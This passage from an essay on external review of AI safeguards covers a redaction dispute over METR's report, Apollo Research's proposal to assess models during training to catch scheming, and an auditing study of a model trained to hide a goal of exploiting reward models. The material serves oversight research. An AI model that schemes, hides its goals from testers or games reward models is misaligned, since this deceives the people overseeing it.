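The redactions have since led to a dispute with the British Parliament, which began on 27 November when Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about METR's report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to supply the unredacted version. White (2026) accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial sensitivity might justify not publishing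 the material but did not rule out sharing it in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne's distinction is a good one. If the concern is that rivals would learn from the evidence, showing it to a second reader bound to secrecy adds some risk of a leak, but much less than publishing it would. A committee of MPs would probably need advisers under the same terms to judge the technical evidence, and each extra person adds to the risk. Whether or not Anthropic accepts, the public will still have to rely on the judgement of people who have seen evidence the public can't see.

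Redactions don't always weaken a review this much. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot exercise on the risk of misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The subject probably explains some of the difference. A study of how fast a company's research is moving depends on facts that rivals would want, such as how much each new method helped.

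A safeguard review should usually be easier to publish than that. The share of dangerous documents a filter caught, the number of attacks a reviewer tried and the best score after each would hardly help a rival build a better model, though the full composition of the fine-tuning data might. Reviewers could therefore ask a company to agree before the work starts that they can publish certain figures, whatever the results. Otherwise they may learn only at the end what the company considers confidential, as METR did when OpenAI had it remove a reference to the draft gpt-oss paper.

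### How far to trust the records

Even a reviewer who can publish freely may have seen a misleading selection of records. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal for stronger audits, addresses this with four assurance levels, based on how much confidence an audit can support. They range from time-limited audits of a system to continuous verification designed to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

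OpenAI's pilots are well short of the highest level of assurance. Transluce has six weeks and Apollo has four months, and OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for further access. The pilots can still be useful, because how much assurance a reviewer needs depends on the claim being checked. A reviewer who attacks the weights only has to trust that the company will release the same model, but one who relies on the company's account of a data filter needs stronger verification, such as a signed record from secure hardware.

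### Following a model through training

The records OpenAI is giving Apollo closely match a proposal Apollo published four months earlier. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that outsiders should examine how a model develops during post-training, the stages after pretraining, as well as test the finished version. They would test intermediate checkpoints, inspect training data and review the developer's decisions along the way.

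Apollo wrote the proposal to help detect scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers don't want. A scheming model could pass every test at the end of training if it chose carefully when to misbehave and nobody could interpret its reasoning well enough to predict its behavior in other situations. Signs of scheming might be visible partway through training and later become hidden. Apollo thinks scheming would likely be much easier to detect at that point, but says it is very uncertain about this. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in making them standard practice.

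The proposal sets other uses aside, and its argument would need changes to apply to safeguards. If fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, that weakness isn't concealed, and a reviewer with the weights can find it by attacking the model. The three kinds of assessment would help a safeguard reviewer in other ways.

#### Tests of intermediate checkpoints

In a checkpoint test, the evaluator questions earlier versions of the model without seeing the training data or algorithms. The developer can run a fixed set of tests and return the transcripts, or let the evaluator query the checkpoints directly. Apollo Research prefers direct access because the evaluator can follow up on surprising answers, but thinks developers should start trying fixed tests immediately.

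The most useful checkpoint for judging a safeguard would be the one from just before the developer added it, because it gives the reviewer the undefended model that outsiders may otherwise lack. Suppose this checkpoint scores 70% on WMDP-Bio and the finished model scores 25%. If the same attack raises the checkpoint to 72% in 50 steps and the finished model to 70% in 60, the defence has added only a few steps to the attack. If the finished model takes 5,000 steps instead, the defence is much more worthwhile.

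This requires fine-tuning the checkpoints, which goes further than Apollo's tests, but the developer could run the reviewer's attack on its own computers and return the scores. The method wouldn't work for data filtering, because the filter acts before pretraining and there is no checkpoint of the same model trained on unfiltered text. Pretraining checkpoints could still show a biology score that started to rise when it shouldn't have, if the assessment also covered that stage.

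Earlier checkpoints can also be dangerous if stolen, because one saved before refusal training lacks that safeguard, however durable it is in the final version. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the related point that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. A safeguard reviewer would want to know who can access the unprotected versions and how long the company keeps them.

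#### Inspection of training data

Data inspection covers the examples used for fine-tuning, the tasks and scoring models used in reinforcement learning, and transcripts of the model's attempts at those tasks. Apollo wants this access mainly because testing a checkpoint can reveal bad behaviour only during the test. If the same behaviour occurred in training, the model may have been rewarded for it many times. The data may also show whether a problem has a single cause that the developer can fix or comes from pressures spread across hundreds of tasks.

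A safeguard can also be weak for different reasons. The TAR team could clean its contaminated retain set, but dangerous facts scattered through billions of pages of web text would be much harder to remove. Inspecting the data would help a reviewer tell which problem a developer has. It would also show the reviewer the forget set and the simulated attacks, so the reviewer could attack the model with different material.

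Apollo Research suggests that the evaluator and developer start by finding two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. The developer then shares only the training data used between them. If a model's WMDP-Bio score rose from 27% to 38% between two checkpoints, the reviewer would know to look in that data for biology that the filter had missed. This works for sudden changes, but it would probably miss knowledge that built up slowly over pretraining, because no two neighbouring checkpoints would differ much.

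#### Review of the developer's decisions

In a process review, the developer keeps a log of what it saw during training and how it responded, for instance by changing a task, adding data or returning to an earlier checkpoint. Apollo worries about the combined effect of many reasonable responses. If a developer keeps adding data until the model's reasoning stops looking suspicious, the reasoning may become a worse guide to what the model will do.

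Safeguard developers can fall into the same trap by testing many versions of a defence with one attack and keeping the best. Imagine 20 versions that are all equally weak. The same attack raises each to a WMDP-Bio score of 50% on average, but individual runs vary with a standard deviation of 8 points. If the developer tests each version once, and the scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest score will on average be about

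$$50 - 1.87 \times 8 \approx 35\%.$$

The developer could honestly report 35% for a defence expected to give 50% on its next test. A reviewer with the weights could discover this by repeating the attack, as Qi and colleagues did with TAR. But if the developer had improved the defence against that attack over many rounds, repeating it might give 35% every time while a different attack gave 65%. From the log, the reviewer could see which attacks the developer had used for tuning and choose others.

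Apollo expects companies to find process reviews considerably easier to accept than data inspections, because they can redact a log and leave the data out of it. It also admits that nobody yet knows how much of this repeated adjustment is acceptable. For a safeguard, the reviewer has a clearer standard, which is whether it works against attacks that weren't used in its development. But a log depends on the developer keeping good records, and failed versions are the easiest thing to leave out.

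All three kinds of assessment can take place during training, so Apollo Research expects them not to delay releases, whereas tests of the final model use up time just before launch. Starting during training could also help safeguard reviewers, who have sometimes had less than a week for their work. They could study the filter, collect attack data and try out their tools on earlier checkpoints. They would still have to attack the final weights, because changes late in training can strengthen or weaken a safeguard.

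### An experiment with training data

There is little direct evidence that reviewers do better with training data. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few comparisons, the exercise that Goyal and colleagues cited in support of deeper access.

The researchers gave a language model a hidden goal of doing whatever reward models score highly, even when users would not want it. Reward models are programs that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the model on invented documents describing supposed flaws of reward models, such as giving any recipe a higher score if it includes chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. They also trained it not to reveal the goal when asked. Four teams who didn't know the goal then had three days to investigate the model.

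The three teams that had the weights and the training data all discovered the goal. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not discover it. The successful teams examined the model's internal activations, questioned it in unusual ways and searched the training data, which contained the invented documents.

This result is encouraging for people who want deeper access, but it is weak evidence about training data in particular. The three successful teams also had the weights, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the weights. With only four teams, chance could also explain the result. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the query-only team. The teams also differed in skill and methods, and they studied a single model, whose training data contained documents that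 came close to explaining its goal.

The task also differed from judging a safeguard. The teams were looking for an unknown goal that the model already had, and didn't have to estimate how long a defence would survive. A safeguard reviewer usually knows what to look for and wants to predict how the model will respond to further training. A more relevant experiment would give some teams only the weights of several defended models and others the weights plus an account of the training, then compare how well each group predicted which defences would fail under a longer attack.

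### Bulk secrets and short ones

Companies would find it easier to open their training records if reviewers could learn what they need without valuable information leaking. Apollo Research distinguishes between information that is valuable only in bulk, such as a training dataset, and information that someone can pass on in a few sentences, such as an algorithmic detail, a data source or a model's architecture.

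A company can protect large secret datasets by keeping them on its own computers and limiting how much data a reviewer can send out. *Deep Ignorance* used 550 billion tokens of training text. At about four bytes a token, that is 2.2 terabytes, so a reviewer limited to 10 megabytes a day would need about 600 years to copy it out. The same limit would protect the transcripts of a model's reasoning, which a rival could otherwise collect in large numbers to train its own model.

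Dangerous text is an exception, because an attacker may need only a small amount. In the *DETER* experiments, 100,000 tokens undid document filtering in the largest model. That is about 0.4 megabytes, which someone could copy out in an hour under the same limit. A cap designed to stop rivals from copying a dataset therefore does little to stop someone from taking its most hazardous part.

Apollo's suggestion for inspecting training data without seeing it needs care for the same reason. The reviewer writes instructions for a model that grades the data, the developer runs the model, and the reviewer receives the scores. The reviewer might also need to see a few examples, such as those with the highest scores, to improve the instructions. That is sensible when reviewing data for scheming, but with a filter against weapons knowledge, the highest-scoring documents would be the most dangerous.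 A safeguard reviewer could instead receive the number of documents above each score and view a small sample in a supervised room, without taking copies.

A limit on data transfer can't protect short secrets, so companies usually rely on nondisclosure agreements. Apollo compares this arrangement to the work of financial auditors, who routinely see information that could move a company's share price, and chip factories, which handle competing clients' designs. Apollo also suggests developing methods on an old training run, whose secrets have lost much of their value. This would be good practice for inspecting a filter, but a verdict on the old model's filter wouldn't apply to a new model trained on different data.

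Most of the information a safeguard reviewer needs is short, and much of it, such as a filter's recall, has little value to a rival. A description of the attacks a developer simulated would fit in a paragraph and would help an attacker more than it would help a competitor. Details of the reinforcement learning method behind a model's refusals could be very valuable to a competitor, because the company may use the same method to improve the model's other abilities. A company could therefore share the recall and the simulated attacks with a reviewer under an ordinary confidentiality agreement, and disclose the reinforcement learning method only if a claim about the safeguard depended on it.
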